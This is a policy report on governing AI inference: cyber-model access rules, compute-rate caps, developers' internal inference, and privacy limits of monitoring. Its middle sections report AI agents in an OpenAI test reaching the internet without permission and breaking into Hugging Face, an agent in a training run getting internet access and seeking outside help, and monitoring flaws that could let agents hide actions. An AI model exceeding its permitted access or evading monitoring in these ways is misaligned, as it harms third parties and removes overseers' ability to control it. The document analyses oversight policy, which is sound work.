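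The companies reply that some rationing is unavoidable when chips are scarce, and that limits stop a few heavy users from slowing the service for everyone else. The price of entry is also low, as OpenAI gives its highest standard tier to customers who have paid $1,000 in total. Both companies also subsidise some cybersecurity users. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services.

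Subsidies make access cheaper, but the companies still choose who receives it. OpenAI says that a purchase doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. This reduces the advantage of wealth but leaves more to the company's judgement. One of its criteria is an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large security company can meet more easily than an unknown researcher. Existing Glasswing members also move into Anthropic's top tier without new approval for the models they already use, while newcomers face a review that involves the US government. A foreign electricity company might reasonably worry that diplomatic relations will affect its review.

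Publishing every detail of the selection process would help attackers pass it. This is the strongest argument for discretion and a good reason to keep some fraud checks secret, but it doesn't justify leaving rejected applicants without reasons or an independent appeal.

Restrictions can also put honest defenders at a disadvantage. Some security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue leaves them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access, which blocked 46 of 50 attempts at attack tasks in the company's own test. An independent researcher who needs to reproduce an attack to fix a flaw may therefore have to join an approved organisation or use a less capable model.

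## Caps on serving capacity

A rate limit applies to one customer at a time, so a provider's total inference can keep growing as it adds customers or runs more agents of its own. A serving cap would put a ceiling on the total inference rate of a system, a company or a country. That rate depends on three things:

total rate ≈ number of copies × tokens per second for each copy × FLOP per token

An operator at the cap could run more copies only by slowing them down or using a smaller model. The cap would apply however the model was trained, so it would also cover a stolen model, a distilled one, or an old one improved by better software around it. Supporters of caps worry mainly about huge numbers of copies working together faster than people can supervise them.

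### The proposal in Keep the Future Human

The most detailed proposal comes from Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, published by the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre argues that nobody could control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that governments should therefore prevent it. He proposes two hard limits for every country that hosts AI systems:

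- 10^27 FLOP for all the computation that goes into any output of a model
- 10^20 FLOP/s for the rate at which a system computes its outputs

Aguirre accepts that compute is a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk. He chose it because regulators can measure it and because AI chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make. When he wrote, no trained system had reached 10^27 FLOP. He doesn't explain why the second limit should be 10^20 rather than ten times higher or lower, though he describes both figures as adjustable starting points.

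An H100 can perform up to 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, so the rate limit is equivalent to 50,000 chips, or about 3% of OpenAI's fleet of 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, which makes the limit 100,000 chips, or 6%. He was probably counting 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast. A law would have to specify the precision, because the same limit allows twice as many chips if it counts 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones.

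Even the lower figure allows a lot of activity. At the 2,000 tokens per second per chip assumed earlier, 50,000 chips could run 2 million software agents, each producing 50 tokens a second.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give an example of how governments could introduce the limits:

1. The US government asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and urges other countries to do the same.
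2. Within about a year, US rules require companies to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers must ensure that any fast-connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote "governor", which also receives data on the cluster's use.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.
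4. The hardware reports directly to that agency. The agency agrees legal limits with the member countries and can later lower or raise them.

The chapter also proposes quarterly reports on models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Companies would start with good-faith estimates and eventually attach to every output a cryptographic proof of the compute used. Developers who stayed at or below a tenth of each cap could avoid the strictest legal liability for harm.

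### What counts as one system

The rate limit applies to an AI system, which Aguirre describes as "connected neural networks and other software", not to a company. The appendix defines connection causally, so a computation counts toward an output if changing its result could have changed the output. The count goes back through the outputs of other AI models to the point where a person made a "significant change" to the input. The inference rate is the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the last one.

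The appendix also offers a shortcut for a single network that runs steadily, which is to use the speed of the whole cluster running it. The two methods can give very different answers:

| Situation | Tracing causes | Measuring the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| A million people chat separately with one model | A million small systems | One large system |
| 10,000 agents on one cluster share notes on a project | One system | One system |
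| Two companies' agents negotiate with each other | Probably one system | Two systems |
| An agent reads web pages that other agents wrote | Possibly one system | Separate systems |

If a regulator treated all of OpenAI's inference as one system, the company would have to cut it by 94%, from about 870,000 H100-equivalents to 50,000. If the regulator traced causes instead, ordinary chats would fall far below the limit. An agent producing 50 tokens a second on the model with 10^11 active parameters used in earlier examples uses 10^13 FLOP/s, one ten-millionth of the cap. Tracing causes fits Aguirre's purpose better because it adds up the compute of cooperating agents and counts unrelated users separately. But the cap would then not limit how many people use a model or how many copies serve them separately.

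The definition leaves operators of cooperating agents several ways to stay below the cap. An operator could have a person make small edits to the agents' messages and claim that each edit was a significant change. It could also delay its results. A system that ran at ten times the limit for an hour and then waited nine hours before releasing its answer would average exactly 10^20 FLOP/s.

The limit of 10^27 operations on total compute might constrain some long-running agents. A system running at 10^20 FLOP/s performs that many operations in about 116 days. If all its earlier work fed into its latest output, that output would then reach the limit, and would reach it sooner with training compute included. However, the appendix's example of enforcement applies the limit only to training, which would remove this check.

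A physical boundary would be easier to inspect. Aguirre suggests that chips could carry a list of the other chips they may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. This limit works better against training, which needs very fast connections, than against cooperating agents, which can exchange plain text. At about four bytes per token, an agent writing 50 tokens a second sends 200 bytes a second. A connection of 25 gigabits per second, far too slow for ordinary large-scale training, could carry the text of 15 million such agents.

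### Why the MIRI draft leaves inference running

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in November 2025 that has the same goal as Aguirre's plan but doesn't limit the total rate of inference. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Existing services, such as current versions of ChatGPT, could continue.

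The reason is partly practical. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence. They write that it is "unclear how difficult" monitoring inference would be, and expect controls on it to be more invasive. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a simpler task, verifying how compute is divided between training and inference, as possible now or soon. That would show how much inference a site does, but not what that inference is for.

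The draft also assumes that running existing models can't do much damage. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that these models didn't "obviously seem capable enough" for their inference to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. They add that once a model could cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control both training and inference. The assumption now looks less safe. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Spending doesn't measure how much the agents contribute, but it does show that inference is a growing part of AI research.

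Several provisions could still limit inference indirectly. The treaty's technical body could restrict how many operations per second chips perform, though only to help inspectors tell permitted inference from training and other banned work. It could also require operators to turn off hardware that inspectors couldn't verify. The treaty's governing council could limit yearly chip production to replacements and "modest expansion", to stop a country from stockpiling chips before it withdrew. A production limit would loosely cap serving worldwide, since total inference couldn't grow much faster than the number of chips and their efficiency. The draft would also slow efficiency gains by restricting research on better chips and on inference algorithms.

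The draft would require operators to keep any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. At the speeds assumed above, an unmonitored group of 16 H100s could still run 640 agents.

### Licences, meters and speed limits

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international control of AI. One of them, by Miotti and colleagues, has a rate cap ten times stricter than Aguirre's:

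| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring starts at | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 500 H100-equivalents) | 10^20 FLOP/s (50,000) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s (50) | 10^19 FLOP/s (5,000) |

Aguirre describes that group's plan, *A Narrow Path*, as more centralised than his own, because all frontier development would go through one international organisation. He would support it too, but thinks it needs even more political will.

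A licence can limit the amount of inference as well as the size of a cluster. Under Aguirre's "metered inference", a chip would stop after a set number of operations, tokens or hours unless the governor renewed its permission. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar scheme, offline licensing, and estimates that firmware updates could bring it to existing chips within a year. Caps built into tamper-proof hardware would take much longer to develop. The paper is mainly about halting training runs, but a quota of operations would also limit inference.

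Aguirre also suggests limiting how fast a model may run. The 10^20 limit would not prevent a single agent from running very fast, because one working a thousand times faster than the 50 tokens a second assumed above would still use only 10^16 FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten's list of policies includes no limit on the number of agents. Such a limit would be hard to write, since one program can act as several agents in turn, and an operator could merge ten agents into one without changing the work they do.

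### How quickly a fixed cap would weaken

A cap set in FLOP/s allows more work each year as chips and software improve. Based on Epoch AI's growth figures, each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work in mid-2026 as a year earlier. Better software adds to this gain. Epoch AI estimates that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins may explain part of the drop.

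Aguirre expects AI systems to need less computation over time for the same performance, so he would let the agency lower the limit. He cites a study in which image-recognition systems needed 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance, and concedes that a compute limit wouldn't be useful for long if the most capable systems improved as fast. At that pace, a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 8,000 after two years to hold capability constant.

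Lower caps are harder to enforce. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. Miotti and colleagues' upper limit is already below that size. Inspectors could still track new chips from the factory at lower limits, because they follow each chip individually, but chips already hidden when an agreement began would become increasingly hard to find.

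A cap at Aguirre's level would also do little to slow the research that weakens it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) projects that, by 2028, the median new algorithm that needs a significant amount of compute will take about 1,000 H100s to develop. Limiting researchers to that level might slow progress, but Aguirre's cap is at least 50 times higher. This is an argument for combining a cap with research restrictions, as the MIRI draft does for training, though these would be far more controversial than a limit on hardware.

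Aguirre replies that a temporary limit is still worth having because it would give governments time to build safety rules and institutions. That is reasonable if they use the time. Because he accepts that the limit would be temporary, he doesn't present the cap as a permanent barrier to superintelligence.

### What a cap would cost and who would pay

A cap that forced companies to reduce their total inference would cut useful work along with harmful work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Under a cap, medical research would compete with spam for the same capacity, and companies would have to raise prices or turn customers away.

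If regulators traced causes, the cap would place very little burden on ordinary users, but most misuse would also fit easily below it. On the model with 10^11 active parameters, 10^20 FLOP/s is 500 million tokens a second, as many as the attacker in the earlier monitoring example used in a month. Aguirre intends the cap only as a backstop against runaway AI and proposes liability, licensing and safety standards for other dangers.

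Companies could also move their inference to countries without a cap, and users would hardly notice. The companies wouldn't need to move their chips, because they could rent chips already there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes remote cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for buyers who can't import advanced chips. A system could also split its agents between countries, so that no single government saw enough of them to know that the system exceeded the limit.

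Proponents accept that a purely national cap would fail for this reason. Aguirre relies on the few companies that make advanced chips and chip-making machines to apply the same controls wherever they sell. Under the MIRI draft, treaty members would generally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty, and the draft suggests that members could also stop those countries from renting chips or using models through an API. Both approaches depend on cooperation between the United States and China, and on China not building a separate supply of chips large enough to let it ignore the rules.

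The effect on competition would depend on how governments divided the permitted capacity. Quotas based on current use would protect the largest companies, since a newcomer would have almost no quota and would have to buy or request more. A limit on chip production could do the same, because a few large companies already own most of the world's AI compute. An equal cap on every system, such as Aguirre's, would restrict the largest operators first and might help smaller rivals. His licensing rules would affect smaller companies too. They start at 10^18 FLOP/s, which he equates with about $5 million worth of Nvidia's B200 chips, so many independent hosts of open-weight models would need a governor's regular permission to operate. Aguirre argues that only a few major companies would face requirements, but this is more accurate for chip makers than for the businesses that run their chips.

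### Existing limits on capacity

No government appears to have adopted a serving cap to make AI safer. Ansari reviewed existing compute thresholds in September 2026 and found none that imposes a duty on inference for users.

Some governments have limited computing capacity for strategic reasons. The American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 restricted chip exports to a large middle tier of countries to keep them at least a generation behind the frontier, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The November 2026 rule on remote access comes closer to a serving cap because its limit includes inference, but it applies only to companies from a few countries, and a licence can lift the limit.

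Electricity shortages and planning rules also restrict capacity. Singapore paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of the land and power they use. Such limits apply to all data centres in an area, including those used for video streaming and bank records as well as AI. A power limit also doesn't fix the amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that 55 megawatts of OpenAI's hardware supplied about 28,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 50,000 two years later. The owner of a site limited to 55 megawatts could therefore have increased its computing capacity by nearly 80% over that period by replacing old chips with new ones.

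## Inference that developers run for their own work

Customer screening and rate limits apply when a company sells inference to someone else. When a developer runs a model for its own research, engineering, testing or training, it is both the provider and the user, so it has no customer to identify, sends no bill and sets its own quotas. If it rents its chips, the compute provider sees one large customer whose identity it already knows. Yet internal inference can involve models more capable than any on the market, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

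### What developers use it for

Developers use some internal inference to generate synthetic data and the attempts that reinforcement learning trains on. They also run research agents, which write code, carry out experiments and analyse the results. Staff test unreleased models too, often with reduced safeguards to see what the models can do.

The EU's training threshold counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data but exempts experiments that improve later models only through what researchers learned. Much of what research agents do probably falls under that exemption, so a company could run a great many of them without bringing any model closer to the threshold.

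### How much of it there is

Public figures for internal inference are scarce. The nearest substitute is an estimate of how much research compute goes to anything other than the final training of a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Period of spending | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
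|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. To estimate what their final training runs cost, Denain and Wu used this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

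A run of 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million.

The results are rough. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because much of it is inference, but the article gives two different ranges for its utilisation, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. One family of video models accounts for much of MiniMax's total. Without it, the company's share falls to about 12%, which Denain and Wu treat as a lower bound. The shares measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed.

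The 77% to 90% of research spending outside final training runs includes small training runs and models that the companies never released, as well as inference. The final runs also include some inference for reinforcement learning. The estimates show that a rule aimed at final training runs doesn't cover most research spending, but they don't show how much of that spending pays for internal inference.

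Anthropic stated in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its most-used internal platform. The compute that many agents need depends heavily on how fast the chips run. At the speeds assumed earlier (50 tokens per second for each agent and 2,000 for each chip), they would need 750 H100s. If long inputs made the chips 40 times slower, they would need 30,000 H100s, or about 2.5% of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A large automated workforce could therefore be hard to notice in a company's total use of compute.

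### The July break-in and the August pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Agents in the test reached the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so checks on its customers could not have stopped them.

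OpenAI apparently supervised its customers more closely than its own test. In a heading in its technical report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) states that its production guardrails would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement after the event.

The agents behind most of the activity used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and OpenAI found that some took greater risks as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. A lower limit on reasoning might have ended many of these attempts early, but it would also have made the test less informative about what a persistent attacker could do.

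OpenAI was slow to see what was happening. In late May, one of its teams noticed unauthorised communication and internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this was. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led the company to its own agents.

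OpenAI alone decided what to stop. It began shutting down the test runs and quarantined the research model's parameters. It also paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed these runs one by one. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August.

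Before July, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all internal inference and training that used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all tool-using inference on Astra. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the inference being monitored.

Outsiders could check only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published a 91-page analysis of the break-in. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, most of which fell outside that week. The week also ended before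 the pause began, so the analysis could not confirm what OpenAI had switched off.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got limited internet access and asked an outside chatbot for help. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after getting an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. If that rule applied to this alert, staff took five times as long as it allowed.

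OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further with simulated attacks. OpenAI itself decided when it had met these conditions.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI described this as 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. The full pause may have been shorter, because OpenAI had said it decided on the wider pause after stopping the first run. It did not plan to resume training the model involved.

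OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. The day before, METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses from a separate pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

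### What the law covers

No regulator ordered either pause. Of the laws discussed so far, California's SB 53 imposes the clearest duties on internal use. Large frontier developers must explain in their published safety plans how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. But the law does not limit internal inference or require companies to report how much they run.

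Its duty to report incidents is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and the July break-in apparently caused neither. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it fitted another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Readings of the EU AI Act differ. Ord's view is that oversight starts only when a developer places a model on the EU market. This has support in the text, which excludes research, testing and development before that point. On this reading, the Act would not have covered the research model behind the July break-in. Ord adds that a company can also avoid oversight by releasing a model everywhere except the EU.

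A broader reading relies on one of the Act's recitals, which exempts a provider's own model used for purely internal processes only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A research agent that writes essential code for a commercial chatbot might not be exempt. Duties to manage systemic risk apply throughout a model's life cycle, so they could also cover internal use of a model that is already on sale.

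New York's RAISE Act has resembled California's SB 53 more closely since it was amended, so it may cover internal use in a similar way. Illinois's SB 315 uses a revenue test to determine which companies it covers, but the test does not determine whether their internal inference is included. It is less clear whether either state goes further than California.

### Reporting the share of compute that goes to automated research

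Ord thinks it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them, because officials might otherwise not know whether progress was speeding up. Along with these disclosures, companies could report each quarter what share of their chip-hours went to customers, training runs, synthetic data, research agents and testing.

Companies may object that these figures would reveal their research strategy to competitors. That is a good reason to send the details to a regulator in confidence, but a weaker reason to withhold them altogether. MiniMax and Z.ai have already published their total spending on research compute, and Denain and Wu hope for similar disclosures when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public. Company accounts would probably still not separate spending on research agents from spending on other experiments.

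Interpreting the share would be harder. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that evidence from inside companies is needed. That evidence can also be poor. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an Anthropic risk report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. METR also thinks Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

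Compute is easier to audit than staff opinions, but it measures effort rather than results. At Anthropic, human review of code has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Doubling the number of agents might produce much less than twice the progress until the company automates review too. A sudden rise in the share of compute that a developer uses for its own inference would give a regulator reason to ask questions, but the regulator would also need evidence of what the agents had achieved.

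### Limiting that share

A legal limit would go further than reporting, but a limit set as a percentage of a company's fleet would be loose. Ten per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 174,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run some 7 million agents at the speeds assumed above. If the fleet quadrupled in a year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, the same percentage would allow four times as much automated research. A company could also lower its percentage by renting more chips to serve customers. A fixed limit in FLOP/s would avoid both problems, though better chips and software would gradually weaken it.

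The definition of "automated research" would matter as much as the size of the limit. Including the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning would restrict one of the main ways of training models, but excluding them would let a company move much of its automated work into training. Counting monitoring toward the limit would discourage it. If the limit is 12,000 chips and monitoring agents takes 20% as much compute as running them, a company could use all 12,000 chips for agents without monitoring, but only 10,000 with it. The rule should therefore exclude monitoring. Excluding all safety research would be riskier, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable.

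Competition is a stronger objection to limiting developers' internal inference than to requiring reports on it. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change which company leads, according to The Next Web. Only weeks after the first pauses began, OpenAI acknowledged that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A national law would bind domestic rivals equally but not foreign ones. A confidential quarterly report would hardly slow any developer down.

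### Evaluators inside companies and tools for pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They could check claims that can't be verified from public records, such as a claim that a pause has stopped a particular kind of inference. The OpenAI reviews suggest that evaluators would need to choose their own dates and have continuing access. Choosing the dates could have let them follow the warning signs back to May, and continuing access could have let them test whether the fixes worked. They would also need to be free to report serious problems to a regulator without the company's approval.

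Such access would expose trade secrets and security flaws, including flaws in other companies' software. NDTV Profit reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said it is up to those companies whether to disclose flaws that OpenAI's agents found. Evaluators could keep technical details confidential but publish which systems they examined, what the developer refused to show them and whether it had kept its commitments.

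The "Pacing the Frontier" letter seeks tools for pacing AI development. Measuring only a data centre's power would be poorly suited to a pause like the one in September, which restricted tool use by certain models, because the same chips could run other models and draw about as much power as before. Attestation could show which model was running, and network traffic records could show whether it was connecting to outside services. An inspector would still have to check access to tools inside the company's network, where research agents do much of their work.

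## Privacy costs and legal limits of monitoring

When a developer monitors its own research agents, it affects hardly anyone's privacy. Monitoring customers is more intrusive because people ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and business plans that they may not have discussed with anyone else. The harm to them depends on how much the monitoring reveals and who can see it.

### From total compute to a police report

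| Form of oversight | What it reveals | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate compute | How much a site or company computes | Provider, regulator |
| Per-customer metadata | When, where and how much each customer uses | Compute provider, model provider |
| Automated content flags | That a conversation matched a category such as violence | Software, then a few staff |
| Retained logs | Prompts and answers | Anyone who later gets access |
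| Human review | A whole conversation, in context | The provider's staff or contractors |
| Report to the state | A name, and often the conversation | Police, who can search a home or make an arrest |

The order is approximate. A classifier processes every word, but it intrudes very little if it discards everything it doesn't flag. Logs that nobody reads cause harm only if a hacker steals them or a court demands them.

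Metadata can reveal private information about users even to an observer who never reads their messages. Ansari notes that Anthropic's API returns separate counts of input, output, stored and reasoning tokens with every request. If a law firm that normally sends 2 million tokens a day sent 40 million a day for a week, mostly at night, a rival who saw this and knew the firm's clients might guess that one of them was about to buy another company. An observer can also infer that someone who uses a companion app from one to four every morning is probably lonely or sleeping badly.

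Metadata sometimes reveals the content. In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University reconstructed 29% of the answers from chatbots they studied and inferred the topic of 55%, even though the traffic was encrypted. The chatbots sent each token in a separate packet, so the size of the packet showed the length of the token. Providers can block this attack by padding the packets or sending tokens in groups. According to Ansari, providers could also log, within two or three years, which "experts" inside a mixture-of-experts model handled each request. Over time, these logs would show whether a customer mostly wrote code, looked up facts or worked through long problems.

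### What providers keep

Ansari's record of providers' terms dates from 22 May 2026. OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. With its approval, customers could exclude content from those logs or get "zero data retention", which also turns off response storage. Google's cloud had a standard 90-day abuse-monitoring tier and a separate 60-day tier for certain advanced models, including Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and recent versions of Claude Opus in work with both civilian and harmful uses. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect identity documents and biometric data in some circumstances.

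An investigator may find that the provider never logged a dangerous request, or deleted the log a month earlier. Keeping logs longer would help investigations, but it would also expose everyone else's conversations for longer.

Even a company with a short retention period may have to keep user data longer if a court orders it to. In May 2025, the judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and covered the conversations of people who had nothing to do with the case.

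### Studying use without reading conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio, which it described in December 2024, to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together, then groups the ones that are near each other.
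3. A model writes a title and summary for each group. The system drops groups that contain too few people or conversations.
4. A model checks the summaries for private details and arranges them into broader categories.

Analysts using Clio see only the summaries that remain after filtering. In a test on about 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. That figure does not measure how much private information remains in those summaries.

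The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides rare behaviour. One person planning an attack would be in a group of one, which the system drops. Clio is better at finding coordinated abuse, and Anthropic used it to discover a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Staff had to trace the group back to its members to ban those accounts, which gives up part of the privacy protection.

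Clio's privacy also depends on models following their instructions to leave things out. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed a system called Urania that adds a mathematical guarantee known as differential privacy. In its simplest form, the guarantee is:

chance of any result with your conversation ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without it

If ε is 0.1, including your conversation can make any published result at most about 11% more likely, so the result reveals very little about you. If ε is 5, including it can make a result up to about 148 times as likely, so the guarantee offers little protection. The system achieves a small ε by adding random noise, which makes small groups even harder to detect.

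### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing uses the trusted execution environment described earlier, a protected area of the chip, to hide prompts, answers and model parameters from the chip's owner, the owner's staff and anyone who has broken into the machine. The owner can still see metadata such as bills and power readings.

Confidential computing doesn't hide data from the program running inside the protected area, so its effect on content monitoring depends on who chose that program. If a customer, whether a hospital or a criminal, rents protected chips and loads an open-weight model, the cloud company can't read the requests, and there is no model provider to filter them. A model provider that runs its own model this way can still filter requests, unless it built the program to hide them from its own staff.

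A compromise would be to put the filter inside the protected area. The hardware would attest that a particular filter had checked each request, and the filter would release only a flag. The customer would know what the filter could report, and the cloud company would know that it was running. This might work for a hosted model, but a customer with full control of the software could encode requests so that the filter didn't recognise them.

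For now, this protection conflicts with content monitoring mainly when customers run their own models, because the four companies Ansari studied don't offer it through their model APIs.

### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Suppose one account in 100,000 is planning serious harm, and a detector catches 99% of harmful accounts while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of innocent ones. In a service with 10 million accounts, the result is:

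| | Harmful accounts | Innocent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | about 10,000 |

The detector flags about 100 innocent accounts for each harmful one, so a flagged account has only a 1% chance of being harmful. To raise that chance to 50%, the detector would have to flag only one innocent account in 100,000, a hundredth of its current rate. If it runs every month and its mistakes are independent from month to month, it will flag about 1.2% of innocent accounts at least once in a year, or nearly 120,000 people.

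Human review makes referrals more accurate but exposes more conversations to reviewers. If reviewers spend 15 minutes on each flagged account, they need about 2,500 hours. If they then refer 90% of the harmful accounts and 1% of the innocent ones to the police, officers will receive 89 correct reports and 100 wrong ones. That error rate may be acceptable if an officer makes a careful phone call, but much less so if armed police go to the person's home.

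The example assumes that the provider knows these rates. In practice, nobody can measure the share of harmful accounts a detector misses, because most of those accounts are never discovered.

### Legal limits in the EU and the United States

In the EU, logs that can be tied to a person are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. A provider needs a legal basis for processing them, may collect only what its stated purpose requires, and must delete them when it no longer needs them. Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion and politics, which often comes up in chatbot conversations. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, but it was written for messages between people, and it is unclear how it applies to a conversation with a model.

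EU law also limits what records governments can make providers keep. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep everyone's metadata, and in 2016 it ruled that governments could not order such blanket retention to fight crime. It later allowed temporary exceptions for serious threats to national security. A law that made model providers keep every user's records would probably face the same challenge.

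The Digital Services Act bans any general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor what users store or send. But if a hosting service becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled. If it does, a European provider that reviewed a credible threat would have to report it.

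The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a provider's own terms largely determine how much it can monitor. The law restricts the government more. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but courts have long held that this mostly doesn't cover business records that people hand to a company. In 2018 the Supreme Court made an exception for long-term records of a phone's location. The Stored Communications Act generally requires the government to get a warrant for the content of stored messages but lets it subpoena basic account records. The Act also lets a provider voluntarily disclose content in a life-threatening emergency. Courts haven't settled how far the Act covers chatbots.

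If a government forced companies to search their customers' chats, a court might treat the companies as the government's agents, and the searches would then need a warrant. American law on child sexual abuse material avoids this by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look.

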